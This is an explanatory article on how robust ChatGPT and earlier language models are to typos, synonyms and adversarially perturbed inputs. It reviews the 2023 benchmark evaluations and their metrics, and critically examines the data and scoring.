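# How robust ChatGPT and other language-model dialogue systems are to perturbed input: the 2023 evaluations and what followed

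## What robustness means for a chat model, and how it is measured

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a dialogue system built on a large language model, a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People write to such systems much as they write to each other, with typos, odd wording and irrelevant remarks. A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer the same, and the unchanged original is the clean input. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance and its answers when the input is perturbed. Researchers measure it by giving a model clean and perturbed versions of the same test items and comparing the results.

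Take a request to a travel assistant:

| Form | What the system receives |
|---|---|
| Clean | book a flight from San Jose to NYC |
| Typo | book a flite from San Jose to NYC |
| Synonym | reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC |
| Irrelevant sentence | book a flight from San Jose to NYC. My sister moved house last week. |
| Paraphrase | can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC |
| Speech-recognition error | book a fight from San Jose to NYC |

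*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) gives the clean request, the typo, the synonym and the paraphrase as examples of what people type to booking systems. A human travel agent would treat them all alike. But if the speech recogniser had turned "San Jose" into "San Juan", the right response would be a different flight, and the error would no longer count as a perturbation.

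Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train the network to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. In instruction tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the developers train it to give the kind people prefer. OpenAI had not published the details for ChatGPT when Wang, Hu and colleagues tested it in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), but they describe it as a GPT-3.5 series model trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

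Pretraining exposes chat models to the many misspellings in web text, which is some reason to expect them to tolerate noisy input. They are also harder to test than older classifiers, because they reply in free text instead of picking a label from a fixed list, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as an answer. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports a separate rate for responses that contain no answer. Without such a rate, a model that doesn't follow the requested format looks the same as one that misunderstood the question.

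### Kinds of perturbation

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the size of the unit they change. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, programmed fourteen perturbations, seven that change characters and seven that change words. Swapping two letters gives "What is the primary lnaguage in Iceland?", replacing words with synonyms turns "precious stone" into "valued rock", and using the wrong verb form gives "What do a barometer measure?" At the sentence level, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, appended phrases such as "and true is true", or a random string of ten letters and digits. They also had text written in six other languages and then translated it into English, which changes the phrasing throughout.

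Later lists of perturbations reflect how people write online. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes emoji, hashtags, spaced-out capitals and a mixture of languages in one message. It also describes how one group ran spoken dialogues through a speech recogniser, worked out which errors occurred and how often, and then simulated those errors in text inputs.

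Typos and other slips that arise by chance are called natural noise. The same typo is an adversarial input if someone selects it because it makes the model fail, and a program can search for such inputs. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical search, which ranks the words of a sentence by their importance to the model's output and then replaces the important ones with misspellings or near-synonyms. When the target model is closed, researchers can run the search against another model, called a surrogate, and try the resulting text on the target.

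A score on natural noise, sampled at realistic rates, estimates how a model will perform for ordinary users, while a score on adversarial inputs tests how badly it can fail. Moradi and Samwald chose natural noise because adversarial cases seldom occur in practice. Zhu and colleagues used search programs with the stated purpose of simulating users' mistakes, a compromise that is common in this literature and somewhat awkward. A typo found by search may look exactly like a user's typo, but the program selected it for its effect, so the measured damage is larger than a typical typo would cause.

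Out-of-distribution inputs are a separate matter. They come from a different kind of data than the model was trained on, as when a model trained on reviews of appliances has to analyse a review of a hotel. Wang and colleagues write the two problems as two quantities for a model $f$ to make small, where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer $f(x)$ when the correct one is $y$:

$$\text{adversarial:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\,[f(x+\delta),\,y]$$

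$$\text{out-of-distribution:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D^{e}}\ \ell\,[f(x),\,y]$$

In the adversarial case, $\delta$ is a change to the input, $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and the maximum selects the most harmful change for each item. The out-of-distribution case averages over different kinds of data $e$, each with its own dataset $D^{e}$. It has no $\delta$ or maximum, and its items have no clean versions to compare with. Outsiders also do not know ChatGPT's training data, so they cannot be sure that any dataset lies outside it.

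*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance, consistency and reliability across many kinds of prompt, and classes the invention of false facts under out-of-distribution robustness. Its "reliability" covers cases where the correct answer changes and the model's answer should change with it, as with "San Juan". This is worth testing too, since a model could be perfectly stable by ignoring its input, but it requires different test items.

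An evaluator must also choose which part of the input to perturb. In most benchmarks, the input consists of an instruction $P$ ("Is this review positive or negative?") and the data $x$ it applies to (the review). Zhu and colleagues argue that a typo in the instruction can do more harm than one in the review, because it appears with every item in the test instead of just one. The boundary is less clear in conversation, where a message like the flight request is both instruction and data. But a deployed assistant often also has a standing instruction from its developer, which someone can proofread once, while users' messages arrive unchecked.

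### The measures and their formulas

Suppose a test has $N$ items. Item $i$ has a clean input $x_i$, a perturbed version $x'_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under perturbation are

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{Acc}'=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i)=y_i].$$

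*DecodingTrust* calls the second of these "robust accuracy" and reports it together with the drop from the clean score.

The attack success rate (ASR) looks only at items the model got right to begin with, and gives the share of them that the perturbation turns into errors:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x'_i)\neq y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}$$

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang and colleagues write this as a sum of fractions, one for each item, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats that formula. It divides by zero whenever the model gets the clean item wrong, so everyone presumably means the ratio of counts.

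A more serious problem is that some papers use "ASR" to mean something else. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang and colleagues report an "ASR" for ANLI, a set of items that people wrote to fool a model. Such items have no clean originals, so the figure can only be the plain error rate, $1-\text{Acc}'$. Their other figures fit this reading; for example, 24.7% on a set of 81 items is 20 wrong answers. An error rate includes questions the model would have failed anyway, and a reader who mistakes it for a standard ASR will wrongly attribute those failures to the perturbation.

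The performance drop rate (PDR), which Zhu and colleagues introduced for perturbed instructions, is the fraction of the clean score that is lost:

$$\text{PDR}=1-\frac{\text{Acc}'}{\text{Acc}}$$

PDR can also be computed from scores other than accuracy, such as those for translation quality, and its main attraction is that it puts different tasks on one scale. A negative PDR means that the model did better on the perturbed version. This name, too, is used inconsistently. *PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines "PDR" as the absolute difference $\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}$, so a negative value there means that the model did worse.

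Worst-case accuracy applies when each item has several versions $x_i^{(1)},\dots,x_i^{(K)}$. It gives credit only if the model answers all of them correctly:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{k}\ \mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{(k)})=y_i]$$

This is the closest practical measure to the maximum in the adversarial formula, though it covers only the versions the evaluators tried. It also falls as $K$ grows. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all ten versions right only about 60% of the time, so worst-case figures from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable. Li and colleagues use two versions, the original and one heavily altered. With four answer options, random guessing would then score 1/16, or about 6%, compared with 25% under ordinary accuracy.

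Consistency leaves correctness out altogether:

$$\text{Cons}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=f(x'_i)]$$

Consistency needs no answer key, which makes it convenient for open-ended questions. Huang and colleagues use it as their robustness score on labelled items. For open-ended ones, they have another language model compare the responses to the clean and perturbed inputs, and count the share of ties. Consistency does not measure accuracy, so a model that answers "positive" to every review scores 100%. It is also affected by randomness unrelated to the perturbation, because chat models normally sample among likely continuations and can give different replies to the same question. Huang and colleagues set this randomness to its minimum, and left out the open-ended scores of models whose platforms did not allow this. Where it cannot be minimised, running the clean input twice shows how much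 the replies differ without any perturbation.

### Two worked examples

Suppose model A falls from 90% to 72% under perturbation, and model B from 50% to 40%. Both have a PDR of 0.20, because each keeps 80% of its original score. But A lost 18 points and B lost 10, and A is still far more useful than B, even on perturbed text. The relative figure may be better for comparing the effect of typos on an easy task and a hard one, but somebody running a service wants the drop in points, because it tells them how many more users will get a wrong answer.

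PDR also does not adjust for guessing. On a two-option task, a model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% has a PDR of only 0.17, although it now does no better than chance.

For the second example, take a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when they are clean and 80 when they are perturbed. Accuracy has not moved and PDR is zero. The answers behind the totals could still look like this:

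| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong when clean** | 10 | 10 |

Ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. ASR is 10/80, or 12.5%. The model answers both versions correctly for 70% of the questions, and consistency is 80% if the ten questions that stayed wrong got the same wrong answer both times. Average accuracy is unchanged, but a user who rephrases a question can still get a different reply.

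As the table shows, ASR counts losses, whereas PDR counts losses minus gains, and both divide by the number of items that were right when clean. ASR can therefore never be smaller than PDR, and the gap between them is the number of gains divided by that same number. For model A, on 100 questions, a PDR of 0.20 could come with an ASR anywhere from 20% (18 losses, no gains) to 31% (28 losses, 10 gains). Huang and colleagues found that perturbations sometimes improved a model's response, though they made it worse much more often.

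### Checking the meaning and the baseline

All these formulas assume that $y_i$ is still the correct answer to $x'_i$. If the perturbation changed the meaning, a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong, and the test understates its robustness.

Perturbations often change a sentence's meaning or mislead human readers. *Adversarial GLUE* generated adversarial sentences with standard search programs, then filtered them, keeping a sentence only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and the label matched the original. Annotators rejected somewhere between half and 70% of the sentences that reached them, 30 to 40% because they disagreed on the label and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. That is enough to invalidate a test that skips this step. The paper reports a higher figure, saying that around 90% of the generated sentences either changed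 the meaning or misled the annotators, but its own breakdown shows that automatic filtering had already removed 60 to 80% because they failed to fool other models or altered too many words. On movie-review sentiment, the average attack success rate was 63% before all this filtering and 6% after it.

The risk depends heavily on the kind of change. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people perturbed sentences alongside the originals. For character edits, repeated words and altered verb forms, the participants judged that 94% kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negation and reordered words, only 39% were still meaningful and consistent with the original label; 12% needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. Negation is meant to change the meaning, so a low figure for that group was expected, but the result is also a reason for caution about automatic synonym replacement. It also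 casts some doubt on their own results for reordered words, because they checked the deletions, synonyms and negations by hand before testing models on them but did not check the reordered sentences.

Li and colleagues propose a cheaper check that uses models. They collect questions that every model under test answers correctly, perturb them, and see whether a strong model still gets them right. If it does, they conclude that the perturbation left the content intact. That inference is sound, but a wrong answer does not show that the content changed. When they moved the answer options in front of the question, which changes no content, the strong model lost 11 points on world history. They attribute the drop to the model's sensitivity to order, which is plausible. A failed check could therefore mean either a damaged question or a fragile model, so human judgement remains the better test.

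Measuring robustness requires a baseline score on clean input, because a score of 60% on misspelled questions could come from a model that scores 95% on the clean ones or from one that scores 61%. Zhu and colleagues ran nine models on clean prompts first and dropped three whose results were already unsatisfactory. The baseline must also use the same items. When Sengupta and colleagues asked annotators to insert abbreviations into airline queries, the annotators could do so for only 99. The researchers compared these with the clean versions of the same 99 queries, since queries that can be abbreviated may be easier or harder than the rest.

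Even a matched baseline can mislead if the clean items were in the model's training data. Li and colleagues suspect this happened with popular benchmarks, because their questions are online. A model that has memorised a question may get a reworded version wrong, and the drop in accuracy then reflects an inflated clean score as much as difficulty with the rewording.

### What earlier models had shown

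By 2021 there was good evidence that the generation of language models before ChatGPT was fragile. These models were much smaller, and researchers normally fine-tuned them, that is, trained a pretrained model further on examples of one task.

Moradi and Samwald tested four models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo) on five tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, and perturbed only the test sentences. With at most one perturbation per sentence, character-level changes lowered scores by 8 to 18 points on average, depending on the model and task, and word-level changes lowered them by 7 to 12. Inserting one letter reduced BERT's accuracy on sentiment analysis from 92.2% to 77.1%, and common misspellings reduced it to 62.0%. Grammatical errors had much less effect, and putting a verb in the wrong number reduced BERT's accuracy by 4 points.

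Perturbing the input could also change the order of the models. In sorting questions by type, BERT scored 90.4 on clean text and ELMo 84.8, but with an inserted letter ELMo led by 80.4 to 77.4. The authors think ELMo was less sensitive to the extra letter because it builds its representation of a word from the characters.

Sengupta and colleagues examined the component that interprets requests in a task-oriented dialogue system, such as one that books flights or plays music. This component performs intent classification, which decides what the user wants, and slot filling, which extracts details such as the departure city. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for both tasks on two standard datasets, ATIS (air travel) and SNIPS (voice assistant commands), and tested it on seven kinds of noise they had seen in a commercial service. The scores below are percentages. F1 combines the share of true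 details that the model finds with the share of the details it extracts that are correct.

| Input | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (average of the matched sets) | 97.9 | 94.5 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Misspellings | 97.4 | 86.5 | 98.7 | 91.2 |
| Abbreviations | 85.5 | 78.0 | 97.6 | 88.1 |
| Synonyms | 76.8 | 91.0 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
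| Paraphrases | 77.8 | 89.8 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| Changed word forms | 97.4 | 94.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 |
| Added punctuation | 98.9 | 87.8 | not tested | not tested |
| All capitals | 72.2 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 5.0 |

The paper reports average losses of 13.5% in intent accuracy and 18.9 points in slot F1. Text in capitals accounts for more than half of each loss. BERT works on fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the version used here distinguishes upper from lower case. Its vocabulary has no entry for "WOULD", so the model receives "W", "O", "U" and "LD", a sequence it had not learned to connect with anything during task training. Misspellings also break words into unfamiliar fragments. They hardly affected intent accuracy, because the rest of the sentence usually makes the intent clear, but they did hurt slot filling, where the misspelled word may be the detail the system needs.

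Synonyms and paraphrases lowered intent accuracy by about 20 points on ATIS but hardly changed it on SNIPS. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the drop on ATIS to the repetitive wording of its training data, from which BERT had learned to associate "flight" with one intent and "plane" with another. As a result, a user who asked for planes from one city to another got information about aircraft types.

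A chat model answering without task-specific training has had no chance to learn that shortcut, and its pretraining text is far more varied than ATIS. But it still receives its input as fragments, so capitals and typos change the fragments it receives, as they did for BERT. The 2021 results were therefore a good reason to test ChatGPT on noisy input, but a weak basis for predicting how it would do.

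## February 2023: the first test of ChatGPT

ChatGPT had been public for less than three months when Wang and colleagues, a group led from Microsoft Research, ran the first broad test of its robustness. Other researchers had already examined its reasoning and its performance in law, education and ethics. Wang's group asked whether training very large models on very large amounts of text had solved the problem of robustness.

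The test was zero-shot, meaning that each model received an instruction and an item, with no worked examples and no training on the task. The authors argue that few researchers can afford to train models of this size, so their performance without further training is what matters to most people. OpenAI did not yet offer an API through which a program could send the questions. In slides for a tutorial, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT (and NLP Foundation Models)* (2023), Jindong Wang, the first author, describes querying ChatGPT through its web page and collecting the answers. One co-author in the United States did all the querying and collecting, because ChatGPT was unavailable in mainland China, where several of the others lived.

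They used the version of 13 February 2023 and warned that later updates could change the results. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) describe this as a general problem with closed models that keep changing in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a version that OpenAI has replaced.

These conditions kept the test small. Wang and colleagues give the total as 2,089 items, but the sizes they list for their nine test sets add up to 2,237. The difference is 148, and two of the sets have 148 items each, so they probably left one of those out of the sum. More than half of the items come from one set, ANLI.

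### Where the items came from

Five of the nine sets come from AdvGLUE, the benchmark that a different group, led by Boxin Wang, introduced in *Adversarial GLUE*. It is an adversarial version of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks:

- SST-2: is this sentence from a film review positive or negative?
- QQP: do these two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing?
- MNLI: does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither?
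- RTE: does the second sentence follow from the first or not?
- QNLI: does this sentence contain the answer to this question?

Boxin Wang's group applied fourteen attack methods to GLUE sentences. The automated word-level methods searched for typos or replacement words that would fool one of three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa, or an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The researchers kept a sentence only if it also fooled the other two and, for word-level attacks, only if at most 15% of its words had changed. Human annotators then checked the labels. Other items contain distractions, such as a random web address or Twitter handle, and some are sentences that people wrote or built from templates.

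The group hid most of the benchmark, so that nobody could train on it, and published roughly a tenth as a development set. To have a model scored on the hidden part, its owner had to upload it to a server. Wang and colleagues therefore used the development set, with between 78 and 148 items per task. For MNLI they used 121 of the 283 available.

ANLI (Adversarial NLI) has the same three answers as MNLI, but human annotators wrote its items to fool a current model. The researchers then trained the model further on those items, and the annotators tried to fool the improved version in the next round. One item describes a Slovakian fashion model who has twice appeared on the cover of *Vogue Italia* and asks whether it follows that she lives in Italy. The right answer is "neutral", since the text doesn't settle it. Wang and colleagues used all 1,200 test items from the third and hardest round.

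To test out-of-distribution robustness, the researchers needed data that ChatGPT had not trained on. They understood that its training text ran to 2021 and suspected that it included the older public datasets, so they chose two datasets released in 2022. Flipkart contains 205,053 customer reviews from the Indian online shop of that name, covering 104 types of product and labelled by sentiment. The researchers kept the 331 reviews that were between 150 and 160 characters long, "to ease the experiments". DDXPlus contains records of about 1.3 million synthetic patients. They drew 100 at random, translated them from French with the dataset's own dictionaries, and presented each record as an age, a sex, a first symptom, and questions and answers between doctor and patient. The model had to choose one of 49 diseases or answer "cannot decide".

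The 2022 cut-off makes sense, but the authors applied it only to these two sets. AdvGLUE dates from 2021, its development set was public, and its sentences are lightly edited versions of GLUE sentences. The authors thought ChatGPT might have trained on all of GLUE, and seeing the original sentences with their labels would have helped it on the perturbed versions. They also concede that even the 2022 data may not have been truly new to ChatGPT, because similar product reviews and medical questions are common on the internet.

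### The scores

Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with nine other models, three of which are in the table. Text-davinci-003 is a close relative of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered through its API. Flan-T5 is an instruction-tuned Google model with 11 billion parameters. DeBERTa is a much smaller classifier, with 435 million parameters, in a version already fine-tuned on sentence pairs like those in MNLI. Lower scores are better on the measure they call ASR, and higher scores are better on F1, which they calculate here over the labels.

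| Test set | Items | Measure | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 | Flan-T5 | DeBERTa | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | "ASR" | 39.9 | 44.6 | 40.5 | 66.9 | 50.0 |
| QQP | 78 | "ASR" | 18.0 | 55.1 | 59.0 | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| MNLI | 121 | "ASR" | 32.2 | 44.6 | 48.8 | 64.5 | 66.7 |
| QNLI | 148 | "ASR" | 34.5 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| RTE | 81 | "ASR" | 24.7 | 34.6 | 56.8 | 60.5 | 50.0 |
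| ANLI | 1,200 | "ASR" | 55.3 | 62.9 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| Flipkart | 331 | F1 | 60.6 | 57.3 | 58.3 | 60.6 | 20.0 |
| DDXPlus | 100 | F1 | 20.2 | 19.6 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

ChatGPT scores best on all six adversarial sets. On Flipkart it ties with DeBERTa, and on DDXPlus it leads text-davinci-003 by 0.6 points. The authors conclude that ChatGPT has a consistent advantage but is "far from perfection", and they were surprised that many of the other models did barely better than guessing.

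They also tested translation from English to Chinese, using 30 sentences from AdvGLUE and reference translations they wrote themselves. They used three measures, the best known of which is BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with the reference. ChatGPT scored 26.3 on BLEU, text-davinci-003 30.6, text-davinci-002 (an older relative) 25.0, and two small specialised translation models 18.1 and 15.2. Text-davinci-003 also scored highest on the other two measures, and on one of them text-davinci-002 scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. The paper's abstract counts translation among ChatGPT's advantages, but this is true only in comparison with the specialised models. Thirty sentences with one reference each are weak evidence for any ranking, and because the models did not translate the clean sentences, the results don't show how much the perturbations lowered translation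 quality.

Two of the paper's examples of failure come from QNLI and contain a random Twitter handle. One asks what kind of body of water is rumoured to hide Genghis Khan's grave, and the sentence paired with it reports a folk tale that a river was diverted over the grave. ChatGPT judged that the sentence did not contain the answer, which is plainly wrong. The other asks what minimum a person needs to teach in Canada, and its sentence says that most provinces require a second bachelor's degree, such as one in education. The official label is that this does not answer the question. ChatGPT judged that it does, and many people would agree. Text-davinci-003 gave the same two answers. ChatGPT may well have answered the Canadian item the same way without the handle, but nobody can tell because the paper doesn't give its answer to the clean version.

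### Error rates without a baseline

The "ASR" (attack success rate) in the table is the plain error rate on perturbed items, although Wang and colleagues give the formula from *Adversarial GLUE* in an appendix. That formula counts only items whose clean originals the model answered correctly. All five of ChatGPT's AdvGLUE figures are instead errors divided by the size of the full set: 59 of 148, 14 of 78, 39 of 121, 51 of 148 and 20 of 81. The standard formula would give those denominators only if ChatGPT had answered all 576 clean originals correctly.

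The column for random guessing adds no further evidence. Its values, 50.0 and 66.7, are the error rates of a guesser with two or three options, but a guesser would get the same values under the standard definition, because its answer to a perturbed item doesn't depend on whether it got the clean one right.

Error rates on a difficult set of sentences can rank models, but without scores on the clean versions they don't show how much the perturbations hurt each model, or whether ChatGPT degrades less than the others. Boxin Wang's group measured accuracy on both clean and adversarial text for the fine-tuned models of 2021. DeBERTa, fine-tuned on each task, scored 96.3% on clean film reviews and 57.9% on the adversarial ones, a loss of 38 points. Averaged over the tasks, its score fell from 92.7 to 60.9, the smallest loss of the ten models they tested. ChatGPT scored 60.1% on the adversarial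 film reviews, which could reflect a loss similar to DeBERTa's or a much smaller one.

Human accuracy is a better standard for "perfection" than 100%. Boxin Wang's group estimated it on the automatically perturbed items by comparing one randomly chosen annotator with the majority, and got 87% for film reviews (SST-2) and 89% for QQP. These figures somewhat overstate human accuracy, because the group had already removed sentences on which annotators disagreed. Even so, ChatGPT was about 27 points below a single annotator on film reviews but only about 7 points below on QQP, although the abstract's general verdict covers both.

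### How firm the ranking is

Some of the individual leads are meaningless because the test sets are small. On SST-2, ChatGPT made 59 errors and Flan-T5 made 60. On QQP, ChatGPT made 14 errors in 78, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying error rates reasonably compatible with that count) of 11% to 28%. The runner-up, text-davinci-002, made 22 errors, and its interval of 19% to 39% overlaps considerably with ChatGPT's. Both models answered the same questions, so an item-by-item comparison could be more decisive, but it would need the individual answers. Even on ANLI, which has 1,200 items, ChatGPT's error rate of 55.3% is hard to separate from the 57.7% of BART, a model with 407 million parameters, because the margin of error on each figure is nearly 3 points.

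Across the five AdvGLUE sets combined, ChatGPT made 183 errors in 576 items (32%) and text-davinci-003 made 248 (43%). That difference is too large to attribute to chance, and that remains true without QQP, where text-davinci-003 did unusually badly. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than 576 independent items would give, because one GLUE sentence can appear several times with different perturbations. Still, it is fair to say that ChatGPT answered these sentences better than the models most closely related to it.

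ChatGPT's lead over the other models is hard to interpret, because some of them may not have been doing the task at all. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical scores in seven of the eight columns of the paper's results, which is unexpected for models so different in size. The label counts in *Adversarial GLUE* suggest that, on three of the tasks, both models gave the same answer to every example. In SST-2, 72 of the 148 sentences are negative, so a model that always answered "positive" would have an error rate of 48.6%. Both models scored 48.7%. Always answering "equivalent" on QQP would give 46 errors in 78, or 59.0%, and always answering "entailment" on RTE would give 56.8%. Both models' scores match these figures. In each case, the answer that fits is the one the paper's instruction to the models named first.

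By far the simplest explanation is that the models repeated one label throughout, though the totals cannot prove it. Flan-T5 has the same three scores as GPT-J and BLOOM on QQP, QNLI and RTE, so on those tasks ChatGPT may have been compared with models that always gave the same answer. A program that always answered "not equivalent" on QQP would have had an error rate of 41.0% and beaten seven of the nine comparison models. Repeating one label is a failure to follow the instruction or to produce a usable answer, and it may have had nothing to do with typos. Testing the models on items without typos would have exposed the problem.

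DeBERTa also looks weaker here than it should. Wang and colleagues report that it got 64.5% of MNLI items wrong, close to guessing, although they chose a version fine-tuned for this kind of question. The DeBERTa that Boxin Wang's group fine-tuned on MNLI got about 42% wrong on the most similar hidden items. The items differ, but a 23-point gap is far larger than sampling would normally produce and suggests a problem with the model version or the set-up. Across the five tasks, the properly fine-tuned DeBERTa of 2021 averaged about 63% accuracy on the hidden set, and ChatGPT averaged about 70% on the development set. ChatGPT's lead is therefore smaller than the table suggests, but it is still impressive because ChatGPT received no task training, while DeBERTa had learned from up to 393,000 examples per task.

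The way the sentences were selected may also have favored ChatGPT. The search programs kept sentences that BERT and RoBERTa misclassified, and DeBERTa is built on similar lines. ChatGPT is a different kind of model, so it might do better simply because it has different weaknesses. Boxin Wang's group replied to this objection that ELECTRA, a model they had not used in the search, also misclassified their sentences, and its average score fell from 93.2 to 41.7. But ELECTRA belongs to the same generation of fine-tuned classifiers, so its result doesn't answer the objection for ChatGPT. A later benchmark, AdvGLUE++, used newer models for the search.

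Microsoft's project page, which accompanies the code, includes results for T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that the paper leaves out. T0's error rate on SST-2 is 36.5%, lower than ChatGPT's 39.9%, so ChatGPT has the lowest error rate on every adversarial set only if T0 is omitted. The paper also gives Flan-T5 scores of 58.3 on Flipkart and 8.4 on DDXPlus, but the page lists those scores for T0 and gives T5 58.8 and 6.3. Someone probably mixed up the two rows when shortening the table. According to the page, running the code will not reproduce the final results, because the models' outputs vary and someone has to clean them up by hand.

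Finally, each published score comes from one wording of the instruction. For QQP, the paper's instruction uses the labels "equivalent" and "not_equivalent", while a version in Wang's slides uses "yes" and "no". The authors acknowledge that better instructions could improve ChatGPT's performance, but they don't report how much its scores changed between the two wordings. The effect could have been large for models that seem to have answered with whichever label came first.

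### The claim about dialogue

The abstract also credits ChatGPT with "astounding performance in understanding dialogue-related texts", which the authors think could be because it was developed as a chatbot. The evidence is an F1 of 20.2 on 100 cases from DDXPlus.

That score is well above the 4.0 for guessing. But text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI did not build as chatbots, scored 19.6 and 18.9. With 100 cases spread over 49 diseases, one or two diagnoses could account for the whole difference between them and ChatGPT. If something sets these three models apart from the rest, it cannot be training for conversation. Wang and colleagues also suggest size as an explanation, but that fits no better because BLOOM, which is as large as they assume ChatGPT to be, scored 0.1.

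The dialogues are also artificial. They are database records of invented patients, written out as questions and answers, without the misunderstandings, corrections and half-finished sentences of real conversation. Scoring is difficult too, because the instruction demands a single word, although 28 of the 49 diseases on the list have names of two or more words. The paper also reports that ChatGPT tended to answer medical questions with informal suggestions instead of a firm diagnosis. It describes this as responsible behaviour, which it may be, but the test gives credit only for a diagnosis from the list.

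The claim does not appear in the abstract of the version presented later that year at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In the limitations section of the longer paper, Wang and colleagues even write that classification tests have "nothing to do with the robustness of ChatGPT for online chatting experience". That is perhaps too strong, since a model that misreads a sentence with a typo in a test will sometimes misread one in a chat. But the study did not include second turns, clarifications from users, or replies that someone had to judge for helpfulness, all of which were part of how people used ChatGPT.

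Flipkart, the other out-of-distribution set, has a different weakness, which is that some of its labels appear to be wrong. One of the five examples printed in the paper is a review that begins "worst product dont buy" and goes on to describe smoke coming out of the appliance. It is labeled positive, so ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 were both marked wrong for calling it negative. Another review, of a product that was "working fine" but arrived in a messy box, is labeled negative. Five examples cannot establish how common such labels are, but they make it risky to read ChatGPT's 60.6 as a failure to cope with unfamiliar text. The instruction also allowed the answer "neutral", while the paper lists the test set as having only two classes. If that is right, every "neutral" counted as an error.

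### Scale and inherited defects

To explain why large models might cope with new kinds of data at all, Wang and colleagues turn to a standard result from learning theory. Let $h$ be a model trained on a sample of $m$ items from one kind of data, $s$, and used on another kind, $t$. With high probability, its error on the new data satisfies

$$\epsilon_t(h)\ \le\ \hat\epsilon_s(h)+d(s,t)+\lambda^*+c(m)$$

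Here $\hat\epsilon_s(h)$ is the error on the training sample, $d(s,t)$ measures how different the two kinds of data are, and $\lambda^*$ is the combined error of the single model that does best on both. The last term, $c(m)$, shrinks as the sample size $m$ grows and increases with the complexity of the family of models. The paper suggests that models like ChatGPT do well on new data because they have a very low training error and a very large $m$, but it calls this analysis informal and not rigorous. A larger model also raises the complexity, which raises the bound, and nobody outside OpenAI could estimate $d(s,t)$ without knowing the training data. The bound also applies to average error over a kind of data, so it doesn't limit the error on sentences chosen because the model gets them wrong.

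The authors are pessimistic about adversarial inputs. They argue that people can always invent new ones, so training data may never cover them all. They suggest correcting errors in the input and training models on adversarial examples, though such training had a modest record. In *Adversarial GLUE*, the best of three robust training methods raised RoBERTa's average on the adversarial items from 50.2 to 53.7 but lowered BERT's from 33.7 to 30.3.

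Both remedies also assume that the people worried about the problem can change the model. Most people who build on a large model did not train it, and Wang and colleagues warn of "defect inheritance", in which a weakness of the pretrained model carries over into products built on it. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to sort customer complaints and find that misspellings that caused errors in the original also cause errors in the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove the old weakness, and Wang and colleagues fear that as models grow, removing it this way could become impossible without the resources of a large laboratory.

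None of their experiments compares a model with an adapted version of it, so the inheritance of defects is a reasonable concern here that they did not test. The remedy Wang proposes in the slides is ReMoS (relevant model slicing), an earlier method that Wang had helped develop. Before fine-tuning, it identifies the pretrained model's weights that matter most for the new task, keeps those and discards the others, which is meant to remove the defects too. ReMoS requires access to the weights, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT in February 2023. People outside the company could change only the input text, which consisted of the user's message and the instruction in front of it.

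## June 2023: perturbing the instruction

The February test of ChatGPT used perturbed sentences and a clean instruction. Four months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), including several researchers from the February test, left the test items clean in *PromptBench* and put typos, synonyms and irrelevant phrases into the instruction, which they call the prompt. They later renamed the paper *PromptRobust*. In its latest version, from July 2024, they count 4,788 adversarial prompts for eight tasks and 13 datasets.

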